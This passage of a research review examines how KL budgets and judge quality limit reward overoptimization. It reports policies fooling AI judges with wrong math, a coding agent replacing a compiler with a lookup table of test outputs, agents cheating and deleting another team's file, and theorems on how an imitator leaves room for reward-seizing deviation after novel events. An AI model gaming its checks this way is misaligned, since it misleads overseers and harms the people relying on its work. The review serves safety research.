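Gao and colleagues then held the reward model fixed and compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy's results resemble the last row of the table, where α and β have fallen in proportion.

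This surprised them, since they had thought a larger policy might overoptimize substantially faster. They suggested, as one explanation, that this kind of training resembles Bayesian updating from the reference policy, and a larger reference is simply a more accurate model of the human demonstrations.

The comparison is also evidence against setting the budget by the gap between the policy and the reward model. The reward model had 12 million parameters, so the smaller policy was 100 times its size and the larger one 500 times, yet the peak hardly moved. A reward model of 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

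Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged. They also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs were not. Their remark about a conflict with other internal findings appears alongside a result on how much data reward models of different sizes need before they improve on chance, though later work has taken it to concern policy size.

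### How much budget the judge's training data can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

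They derived this shape from a simple model in which answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, then

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise this limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the budget grow with log(pM). Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies M by 500, which would justify about 6.2 more nats. Their guarantee of what a policy can achieve grows only half as fast, so a cautious increase would be about 3.1 nats.

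In the model, σ affects how much a policy can gain but not the recommended budget. This would fit Gao and colleagues' result if a larger policy's answers vary less in quality, though neither group tested that explanation.

The recommendation has weaker support than the fit suggests. The proof assumes an ideal proxy that makes the best possible use of the data. It shows where extra optimization stops helping such a proxy without doing harm, but a real proxy could start doing damage earlier. The experiments tested the height of the peak, not the KL budget at which it occurs, which is what the advice is about. They also used a single reference policy, so they can't show whether a stronger policy would need a different budget.

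### Twelve policies and judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) varies both the policy and the AI judge, and compares two explanations of how soon a policy learns to fool the judge. The first is that this depends on the gap between them, so a judge that is further ahead of the policy should take longer to fool. The second is that it depends on how good the judge is, regardless of the policy.

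The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 2,000 worked solutions to grade-school math problems, the smaller model solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger solved 61%. Wang then trained them by reinforcement learning, using a frozen language model as the judge. Wang gave the judge the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. No KL penalty held the policies near their starting point. Wang tested 12 policy-judge pairs, using eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and ran each pair two to four times.

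The policies learned to write fluent solutions that contained mistakes. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge still approved the solution.

No pair improved its average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points, but the judges accepted more answers in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded acceptance. With the weakest OLMo judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded answers that were actually correct, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge had caused that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even when correct answers were rewarded.

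Accuracy hardly rose, so this study, unlike Gao and colleagues', has no peak from which to read off a best budget. Wang could measure how soon and how thoroughly each policy fooled its judge, but training should not necessarily have stopped when hacking began.

The table gives the judge's accuracy before training as an AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The depth of hacking is how far the judge has moved from its initial error rate toward accepting every wrong answer, averaged over training steps 101 to 150.

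| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | AUC, 1.5B policy | Depth, 0.5B policy | Depth, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.677 | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.808 | 81.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.873 | 37.4% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 0.697 | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | – | 67.3% | – |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | – | 98.9% | – |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | – | 85.3% | – |
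| Qwen3 0.6B | – | 0.702 | – | 98.0% |

More accurate judges were hacked less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between accuracy and depth (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the capability gap was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Within each family the larger judge did better, but size did not reliably predict performance across families. Judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 37% to 85%.

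Wang also planned a direct comparison between the 0.5B policy paired with the 3B Qwen judge and the 1.5B policy paired with the 7B Qwen judge. The first judge was further ahead of its policy, so if that gap determined when hacking began, the first pair should have lasted at least as long as the second. Instead, hacking began after about 17 training steps and 5.0 to 7.3 nats of KL in the first pair, compared with 45 steps and 13.5 to 15.8 nats in the second. The more capable policy moved about twice as far in KL before hacking began, and it was trained against the better judge.

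The KL figures are the weakest part of this comparison. Wang planned to measure it in training steps and added the KL version later, and only two of the four runs with the 7B judge had the measurements needed for that version. A second planned comparison gave the same result when measured in training steps.

Twelve judge-policy pairs are too few to show whether judge accuracy or the gap is the better index. Wang defines the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. With only two policies, the gap is just the judge's log-odds minus one of two constants. For both the depth and the start of hacking, the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. The pairs also share judges and policies, so they provide less evidence than twelve independent pairs would.

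The effect of policy capability is easier to see where both policies faced the same judge. With three of the four shared judges, the larger policy's hacking was no deeper than the smaller one's. With the fourth, the 7B Qwen judge, it was deeper, but the difference disappears after correcting for right answers that the scoring program misread. Under that judge, the larger policy began hacking at about 1.09 times the smaller one's KL divergence, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.9. In training steps, the larger policy was faster to reach a high level of hacking with the 7B judge but slower to reach a lower level with the 3B judge.

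In the table, the larger policy did not hack the four shared judges more deeply, even though all four had a lower AUC on its answers, which should mean deeper hacking. This complicates using AUC as the index, because AUC ranked judges better than it predicted the effect of changing the policy. A developer choosing between judges should probably test them on the same set of answers.

The study barely covers judges that are weaker than the policy, which may be the most important case as models improve. Its only judge smaller than the policy solved about as many problems as the policy did. That judge showed no sign of a gap effect, but the comparison judge already accepted nearly every wrong answer, so the smaller judge had little room to do worse. Wang cites work by Kenton and colleagues in which weakening a frozen judge further below the policy sped up hacking. This result fits both explanations,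 because weakening the judge lowers its quality and also widens the gap.

### Sudden changes with capability

The policies in these experiments differed in size by a factor of three to five. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, with less reassuring results. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulations: traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly.

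In one traffic task, the designers want short commutes but reward high average speed. Small networks learn to merge a car onto the highway, which slightly slows the traffic behind it. Networks above a certain size keep the car stopped on the ramp. This raises average speed because most cars are already on the highway and no longer slow down for the merge, but the people on the ramp never finish their commute.

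A budget schedule fitted to the smaller networks would not have predicted this. But not every gain in capability is dangerous. When Pan and colleagues rewarded an Atari pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the actual game. Capability also has more than one dimension. In another Atari task, true reward fell with longer training but not with larger networks.

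These agents had no reference policy and no KL limit, so the experiments show what capable optimizers do with an unlimited budget. A KL limit measured from a small traffic network might well have prevented the worst behavior, because a network that reliably merges assigns very little probability to waiting on the ramp forever. The results are good evidence that capability can make a flawed proxy more dangerous, but weaker evidence about how a KL budget should change with capability.

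### Cheating by recent agents

Tests of current coding agents seem to contradict the premise that more capable models exploit a flawed measure more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. Nearly all models passed the visible tests, but those with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, had smaller gaps.

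Much of this trend probably reflects programming skill. Most of the gap came from features that worked alone but failed in combination. For example, a database could join tables and group rows but not do both in one query. A weak programmer can produce such a database without trying to game the tests, and deliberate exploits were rare.

One of the exploits shows how selection can favor cheating. An agent building a C compiler first wrote a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the expected outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure kept it because its visible score was higher. Across the benchmark, longer searches did not reliably shrink the gap between visible and hidden scores.

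The gap also grew with task length. For every tenfold increase in the amount of code required, the 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points, although length explained only a fifth of the variation. People tend to give better models longer tasks, which could offset some of the improvement.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. Cheating here includes crossing boundaries as well as fooling a scorer. For example, one agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that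 another team was still using.

Some of the most capable models cheat very little, so capability alone doesn't make an agent cheat often. The cheating rates don't isolate the effect of capability, because developers also train their models differently. The rates also don't show what would happen if someone optimized one of these models hard against a flawed score.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on circumstances. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Stricter instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after being warned. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. A developer who sets a budget from a lone agent's cheating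 rate could badly misjudge how often the same model cheats in a team.

### Why a nat from one method is not a nat from another

Even with the right index, a KL budget works only for the optimization method the developer calibrated it for. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. In best-of-n, KL grows roughly as log n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A cap tuned for reinforcement learning would therefore be too loose for best-of-n, and using a best-of-n cap would stop reinforcement learning too early.

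The underlying problem is that KL measures every change in behavior, whether or not it affects the reward. Suppose a model chooses between "color" and "colour" at random in 20 separate places. Training it to use the American spelling every time adds 20 log 2, or 13.9 nats, of KL without affecting safety. A rare exploit, by contrast, can become far more common with almost no increase in KL, as in Kwa and colleagues' example.

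The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of against KL, although reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping early, but didn't increase the gold reward at any given divergence. They cautioned that this result could depend on their training settings.

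Wang's finding that hacking began at 5 to 7 nats also comes from short math answers and one training recipe, so it is little help in choosing a safe budget for an agent that writes software all day.

### Policy, judge or gap

The evidence favors using the judge's quality to decide how far to optimize against a learned proxy. Better reward models changed where true reward peaked in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and more accurate judges held up better in Wang's. A stronger policy didn't consistently need a smaller budget in either. The capability gap between policy and judge is a less convincing guide, because predictions based on it failed in Wang's planned comparisons and the peak didn't move when Gao and colleagues changed the relative sizes of policy and judge. The gap could still matter when the policy is far more capable than its judge, but few experiments cover that case.

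If the budget were indexed to the judge, a developer who upgraded the policy but not the judge would keep roughly the same budget, subject to new tests for the kind of sudden change that Pan and colleagues saw. A better judge could justify a larger budget even with the same policy. The drawback is that a weak judge would limit how much anyone could gain from optimizing a strong policy.

A more capable reference may still give more probability to harmful plans that work, which was the earlier reason for shrinking a budget. Gao and colleagues and Wang measured average answer quality, which can keep rising even as a rare disaster becomes ten times as likely. A developer who worries about both average quality and rare disasters should calculate one budget from the judge's quality and another from the reference's harm rate, and use the smaller.

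The judge's quality is easier to measure than the harm rate, at least when somebody can tell which answers are correct. Wang could measure it because every math problem came with an answer. For work that people can't reliably check, a developer would have to estimate the judge's accuracy from labels that may contain the same mistakes the judge makes. The developer could then set too large a budget on the tasks where the judge is easiest to fool.

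## A KL budget on Mixtral: why a more accurate imitator does not justify a larger budget

A developer might also tie a KL budget to the accuracy of the reference, but Cohen and colleagues argue that a more accurate reference does not justify a larger budget. Nobody can write down a trusted person's policy, so the reference is often a language model trained to predict what people do. The argument for a larger budget is that a more accurate model is closer to those people, so an agent that stays close to the model should stay close to them too.

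### Close to the model but far from the person

Suppose a trusted engineer never deletes the backups, and a model of the engineer gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. The engineer's KL divergence from the model is −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, so the model is an excellent imitator. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the engineer, because the agent sometimes deletes the backups and the engineer never does. With a KL budget of about 6.9 nats relative to the model, the agent could delete the backups every time. Cohen and colleagues' counterexample has the same two-outcome structure, and the probability that corresponds to deletion can be arbitrarily small.

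KL divergence depends on direction. Training reduces KL(person‖model), which is large when the model gives almost no probability to things people do, but hardly changes when the model gives a little probability to things they never do. Safety requires a small KL(agent‖person). KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so an agent and a person can both be close to the model without being close to each other.

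More data does help when situations repeat. If the engineer has faced the same choice N times and never deleted anything, a simple Bayesian estimate puts the chance of deletion at 1/(N + 2). Deleting every time then uses about 6.9 nats of the agent's budget after a thousand observations and 13.8 after a million, so for such choices the budget could grow with the logarithm of the data. But Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns situations that have never come up before.

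### What a new event makes possible

The theorem treats the agent's lifetime as one sequence of actions and observations, in which trusted humans chose the first k actions. The imitator, ξ, is Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor. It gives every computable explanation of the humans' behavior a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of the explanation's program in bits, and then reweights the explanations by how well they predict the data.

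Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let U be the utility the agent maximizes, such as its total proxy reward, and let E be an event that a program can recognize, such as the arrival of the agent's first email in Welsh. Theorem 1 says that if E happens for the first time after a history h, then for any target v below the best achievable expected utility, some policy π beats the target and satisfies

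KL(π‖ξ) < ln 2 × [K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d].

Here ξ(h) is the probability that the predictor assigned to the history, and d is a constant for the code that plans ahead. The divergence covers the rest of the agent's life. (The published statement divides by ln 2 where the proof multiplies, so its bound is looser but still true.) The bound means that once something simple and new has happened, the agent can get nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence no larger than the length of a short program.

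The proof constructs that program by taking any explanation of the humans' behavior and adding an instruction to stop behaving that way and maximize U once E has happened. If the addition takes Δ bits, the new program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the original. The two programs make identical predictions before E, so data from before E cannot change their relative weights. Since every explanation has a modified version, the modified versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight when E happens. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that a reward maximizer would give it, so the maximizer's divergence from the imitator is at most Δ ln 2 nats, or 13.9 nats if Δ is 20 bits.

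That KL divergence covers a whole lifetime of maximizing, because after a few actions consistent with a switch to maximizing, the imitator starts to predict more of the same, and further maximizing adds almost no divergence. The agent can also imitate the humans until E happens and save its whole budget for that moment.

The number of human demonstrations, k, doesn't appear in the bound. A longer history affects the bound mainly because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one takes longer to describe. The term K(v × ξ(h)), the number of bits needed to specify when the program should stop searching for a better policy, can also grow slowly, but an instruction to search for some enormous round number of steps would work as well and take fewer bits.

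How alarming this is depends on Δ. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, and a program containing a planner, a reward function and a test for E could easily take several hundred. At 300 bits, the bound is 208 nats. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a 20-nat budget is unsafe, though the KL divergence actually needed may be well below the bound. It does give a reason to expect that a budget too large for one imitator will still be too large after much more training. The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is harmful, as it would be if the surest way to get it were to seize control of the reward signal.

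### How slowly the safe budget can grow

By Proposition 2, as the history lengthens, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as log t or log log t. The proof uses the fact that "it is now step T" is a new event when step T arrives, and that some very large numbers have very short descriptions.

Part of this slowness comes from moments that no real agent will reach, such as step 10^(10^10), but simple events also occur much sooner. An agent always passes a power of two before its age doubles, and naming 2ⁿ takes about log₂ n bits plus a small overhead. Going from a billion steps to a trillion raises n from 30 to 40, which adds less than one bit to the description. A thousandfold increase in data might therefore justify less than 0.7 nats of extra budget for new situations, compared with 6.9 nats for situations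 that repeat. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Replacing KL with total variation would be worse. Total variation measures how much probability has moved, regardless of where it went. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent limited in this way raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its proxy, even when the reference is the trusted person. A total variation budget of 0.01 would let the agent take a forbidden action 1% of the time even if the reference never takes it, which any finite KL budget would prevent.

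### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model played the student and also served as the reference policy. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received a higher reward for more positive replies. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

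The usual per-token penalty worked badly because the reward outweighed it once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a hard cap into the policy. At each token, the network set how much of its remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the network's distribution with Mixtral's to match that amount. The budget rose from zero to its final value over the first half of training. They ran three experiments with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because its agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

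The agents drifted toward empty replies. If the teacher and student both said nothing, the classifier rated the student's silence as neutral, which was worth 0.5, and short turns left room for more turns. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget early to establish the pattern. Continued silence then used little more of the budget, because Mixtral itself predicted it. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat agents didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or make silence reliable, but they used nearly all of it moving in that direction.

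GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the agent named first, with 95% intervals of about 2 to 5 percentage points either way.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

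Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they infer that the agent was more than 10 nats from the human data while staying within 10 nats of the model. This inference rests on a guess about data that nobody checked, and it is strongest for an agent that is almost always silent. If an agent were silent in only half its episodes, the same rarity would imply a divergence of just 4.3 nats.

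The experiment confirms that a real imitator leaves room for simple, inhuman behavior and that an agent can exploit this with little KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues think this helps explain overoptimization. They acknowledge that they didn't verify the theory's claim that near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal. Silence is simple anyway, and probably happened to be optimal for this reward. The experiment also didn't show any agent waiting for an unprecedented event before changing its behavior. Because they used only one base model, the experiment can't show whether a more accurate imitator would have allowed a larger budget. The conclusion that it would not is based on the theorem.

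### Total KL and KL per token

Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total budget fixed, which halved the average KL per token. The 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often, although a lower average might be expected to keep agents closer to the base model. A 10-nat agent in a short conversation and a 20-nat agent in a long one both average 0.04 nats per token, but the 20-nat agent can use twice as much KL to establish a bad pattern at the start. This supports Cohen and colleagues' advice to measure KL over a whole episode.

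Training code often computes KL token by token. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes a popular method that defines a KL loss for each token and sums the gradients. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), some systems then divide KL by sequence length. The token count depends partly on the tokenizer, which may encode "2024" as one to four tokens. A more serious problem is that a cap on average KL per token lets total KL grow as the task gets longer.

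A cap on every token has the same weakness. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) derives a bound on a sequence's total KL from a threshold on each token, and the bound grows with the number of tokens. A fine-tuned model's actual divergences from its base model are usually far below the threshold, but an agent looking for ways to use its budget may not behave like a typical fine-tuned model.

Tight limits can make a model much less useful. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks without a KL penalty exploited its grader in 49.8% of cases under the system prompt used for training. A stronger penalty suppressed the cheating, but mostly by preventing useful change, and accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a similar trade-off and tests an alternative, in which a second network learns to distinguish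 human demonstrations from the model's answers, and the model is rewarded when the network classifies its answers as human. This nearly matched the accuracy of training on the true reward, with very little cheating, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. It worked because cheating was still rare in the demonstrations, so the second network could learn to recognize it once the model did it often. The network could not learn to recognize a catastrophe this way if it happened only once.

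### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference to the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator considers many models of the person at once, ranks them by posterior weight, and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any remaining model gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

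Suppose one plausible model of the engineer gives a 70% chance of archiving the backups, 30% of leaving them alone and 0% of deleting them, while another gives 60%, 39% and 1%. The pessimistic imitator archives them 60% of the time, leaves them alone 30% of the time and never deletes them. It asks the engineer the remaining 10% of the time.

If the true model of the person is among the candidates and has prior weight w, it remains in the selected set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. It follows that

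KL(agent‖person) ≤ KL(agent‖pessimistic imitator),

so a budget measured from this imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person. If the person would never take some action, no finite budget allows it. The programs that behave normally until E and then maximize reward are still among the candidates, but as soon as E happens they disagree with the true model, and disagreement leads to a request for help. Cohen and colleagues sum up the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

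An agent with this reference must be free not to act, because there may be no policy within its budget. A designer can assign zero utility to unfinished histories, so that the agent acts whenever it is allowed to.

The main cost is the person's time. If θₜ is the probability of a request at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

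Requests therefore become rarer, though they may never stop. For example, if θₜ were 1/√t, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the agent would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

In a simulated travel agency, the imitator chose restaurant features for three fussy clients who quit if the choices didn't match their tastes. There were 531,441 possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client's request, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so it is almost useless for estimating how much help the imitator needs in practice.

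The imitator might have to ask for help much more often if many candidate models are treacherous, meaning they imitate the person perfectly until a moment of their choosing. When *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) presented the work online, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what would happen if each of these models chose a different moment. The imitator might then have to ask for help once per model. Christiano thought that treacherous models could plausibly have 2¹⁰⁰ times the prior weight of the true model, since an extra 100 bits is very little in a model of a trillion bits.

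Cohen expected the ratio to be far smaller, because a treacherous model must predict what the person would do and also determine when to deviate, which should take a longer program. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, for example when it generates the subroutine. Cohen also expected treacherous models to deviate at the same few important moments, so one request would expose many of them. Christiano answered that a competent model would avoid deviating when the imitator was likely to make a request. Neither could settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on the prior.

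Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, sketched a simpler rule for yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that treacherous models have a total weight of at most ε. The system acts only when the weight behind one answer exceeds that behind the other by more than ε, and otherwise asks the person, so the treacherous models can't tip the decision. Christiano agreed that this settled how many requests a deterministic person would receive, but the number still depends on how ε compares with the weight of the true model.

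Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently for something as complex as a language model. A small set of trained models could stand in for the plausible candidates, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a set where a catastrophe is possible, because it might leave out the one model that matters.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that runs on existing models. A developer has several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model gives to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R rejections, it gives no answer. The risk of a harmful answer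 is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, so if R is 10 and that average is 1 in 1,000,000, the risk is at most 1 in 100,000.

To keep its guarantee, the algorithm leaves some prompts unanswered. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, it fails to answer 35% of the time after ten attempts, and with a 1% chance it fails 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may agree very little on the probability of particular answers. The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't cover harm that builds up over many calls.

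### Handing control to a mentor

On LessWrong, readers of Cohen and colleagues' paper raised the broader objection that keeping an AI close to a person works only until one wants it to do something the person couldn't do. One reader argued that people can judge results even when they couldn't imitate the method, and would happily reward a cure for malaria even if they wouldn't have taken some of the steps themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection. They aim for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic, and offer no route to the best possible results.

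Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) drop the KL budget in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent maximizes expected reward, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects little gain from trying something new and considers a large loss possible. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI system. With L = 1,999, a 0.1% chance of getting −L forever is enough to trigger the handover. The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn from the mentor.

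Their capability theorem says that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows roughly as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 in a million steps if one ignores the constants. A supporting result limits the expected number of safety handovers to

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where γ is the discount factor for future rewards and w is now the prior weight of the true environment. With L = 1,999, γ = 0.99 and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 14 million steps. It doesn't grow with the agent's lifetime, but it could take up a large part of a short one.

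The safety theorem uses the same link between novelty and short programs that made the KL budget unreliable. The prior always gives some weight to the possibility that a new event E will bring a reward of −L from then on, and it gives more weight when E is simple. As a consequence, if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. A catastrophe that takes 30 bits to describe requires an L of more than a billion, even if C is zero. Each further bit doubles L, which roughly quadruples several terms in the bound on how far the agent falls short of its best mentor. To choose L, a developer must know how complex the relevant catastrophes are, and that the mentors will never cause them, even when they take over in a situation that the agent has created.

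The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it also avoids simple, beneficial results that no mentor has achieved. More capable or adventurous mentors would give it more freedom, if someone could establish that they were safe. Like the ordinary Bayesian imitator in Theorem 1, the agent is not computable. However, Ebtekar and Cohen cite *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) as evidence that developers can train pessimism into neural networks. In that paper's experiments, a policy trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one. Ebtekar and Cohen also leave open a problem that quantilizers share. The agent might build a successor that lacks its constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

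## Conformal policy control: setting the limit from a safe policy's record

A developer who wants harm in fewer than 1% of decisions still has to translate that figure into a quantile or a KL budget. To do this with conformal policy control, the developer runs a policy whose average harm is already acceptable, records what happens, and uses the record to decide how far a newer policy may depart from the tested one. The tested policy is usually the weaker of the two, so this is one way to measure departure from a deliberately weaker reference. Unlike the pessimistic imitator, the agent doesn't have to ask a person for help. "Conformal" refers to a family of statistical methods that use past cases to guarantee something about the next one without assuming a particular model of the data.

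### From a record to a limit

Prinster and colleagues call the tested policy, π₀, the safe policy. The user sets a risk tolerance α, the highest acceptable average loss. A loss is any measure of harm between 0 and a maximum B. For harm that either happens or doesn't, B is 1 and the average loss is the harm rate. The developer runs the safe policy, records the loss from each action, and sets part of the record aside for calibration. The rest can help train an optimized policy, π₁.

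The agent then follows a compromise between the two policies. It gives each action a probability proportional to

min[π₁(a), β π₀(a)].

A very small β reproduces the safe policy and a very large one the optimized policy. The capped probabilities sum to ψ, usually below one, so the agent divides them all by ψ. An action can therefore become up to β/ψ times as probable as under the safe policy, and β/ψ may be well above β.

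Suppose an old maintenance agent makes routine patches 90% of the time, thorough repairs 9% of the time and harmful shortcuts 1% of the time. Training on a flawed score produces a new agent that makes routine patches 10% of the time, thorough repairs 50% of the time and harmful shortcuts 40% of the time.

| β | Routine patches | Thorough repairs | Harmful shortcuts | Largest actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
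| 0.11 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 30% | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 5 |
| 5 | 17% | 75% | 8.3% | 8.3 |
| 10 | 14% | 71% | 14% | 14 |
| 40 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 40 |

Repairs and shortcuts grow by the same factor until β reaches about 5.6. After that, a looser limit brings more shortcuts and fewer repairs.

If the user accepts shortcuts in 5% of decisions, the right limit is β = 1. Nobody knows the true harm rates, but the developer can estimate the limit from the record by weighting each action by its new probability divided by its old one. At β = 1, each recorded repair or shortcut counts five times and each routine patch counts 0.56 times. The calculation also adds one imaginary action with the worst possible loss and the largest weight, to account for the next action, whose loss is not yet known.

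The search raises β from its smallest value until the estimated loss exceeds α, then returns the last value that passed. With 1,000 recorded actions in exactly the expected proportions, it returns β = 0.84, which gives 41% repairs and 4.6% shortcuts. With 100 actions, the imaginary action has more weight in the estimate, and the search returns β = 0.34, which gives 23% repairs and 2.6% shortcuts. More testing of the same reference thus justifies a larger budget.

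The direction of the search matters because estimated risk doesn't always rise steadily with β. A developer who tested every β and chose the most aggressive one that looked safe would tend to pick a value whose risk the sample understates by chance. If the developer instead searches upward and stops at the first failure, a lucky estimate at a higher β can't affect the choice.

To act, the agent can draw an action from the safe policy and accept it with probability min[π₁(a)/(βπ₀(a)), 1], repeating until it accepts one. At β = 1 in the example, it accepts every repair and shortcut but only one in nine routine patches, and needs five draws on average. For large β, drawing from the optimized policy and rejecting actions that exceed the cap usually takes less computation. With either method, a user can change the risk tolerance without retraining.

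### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem states that

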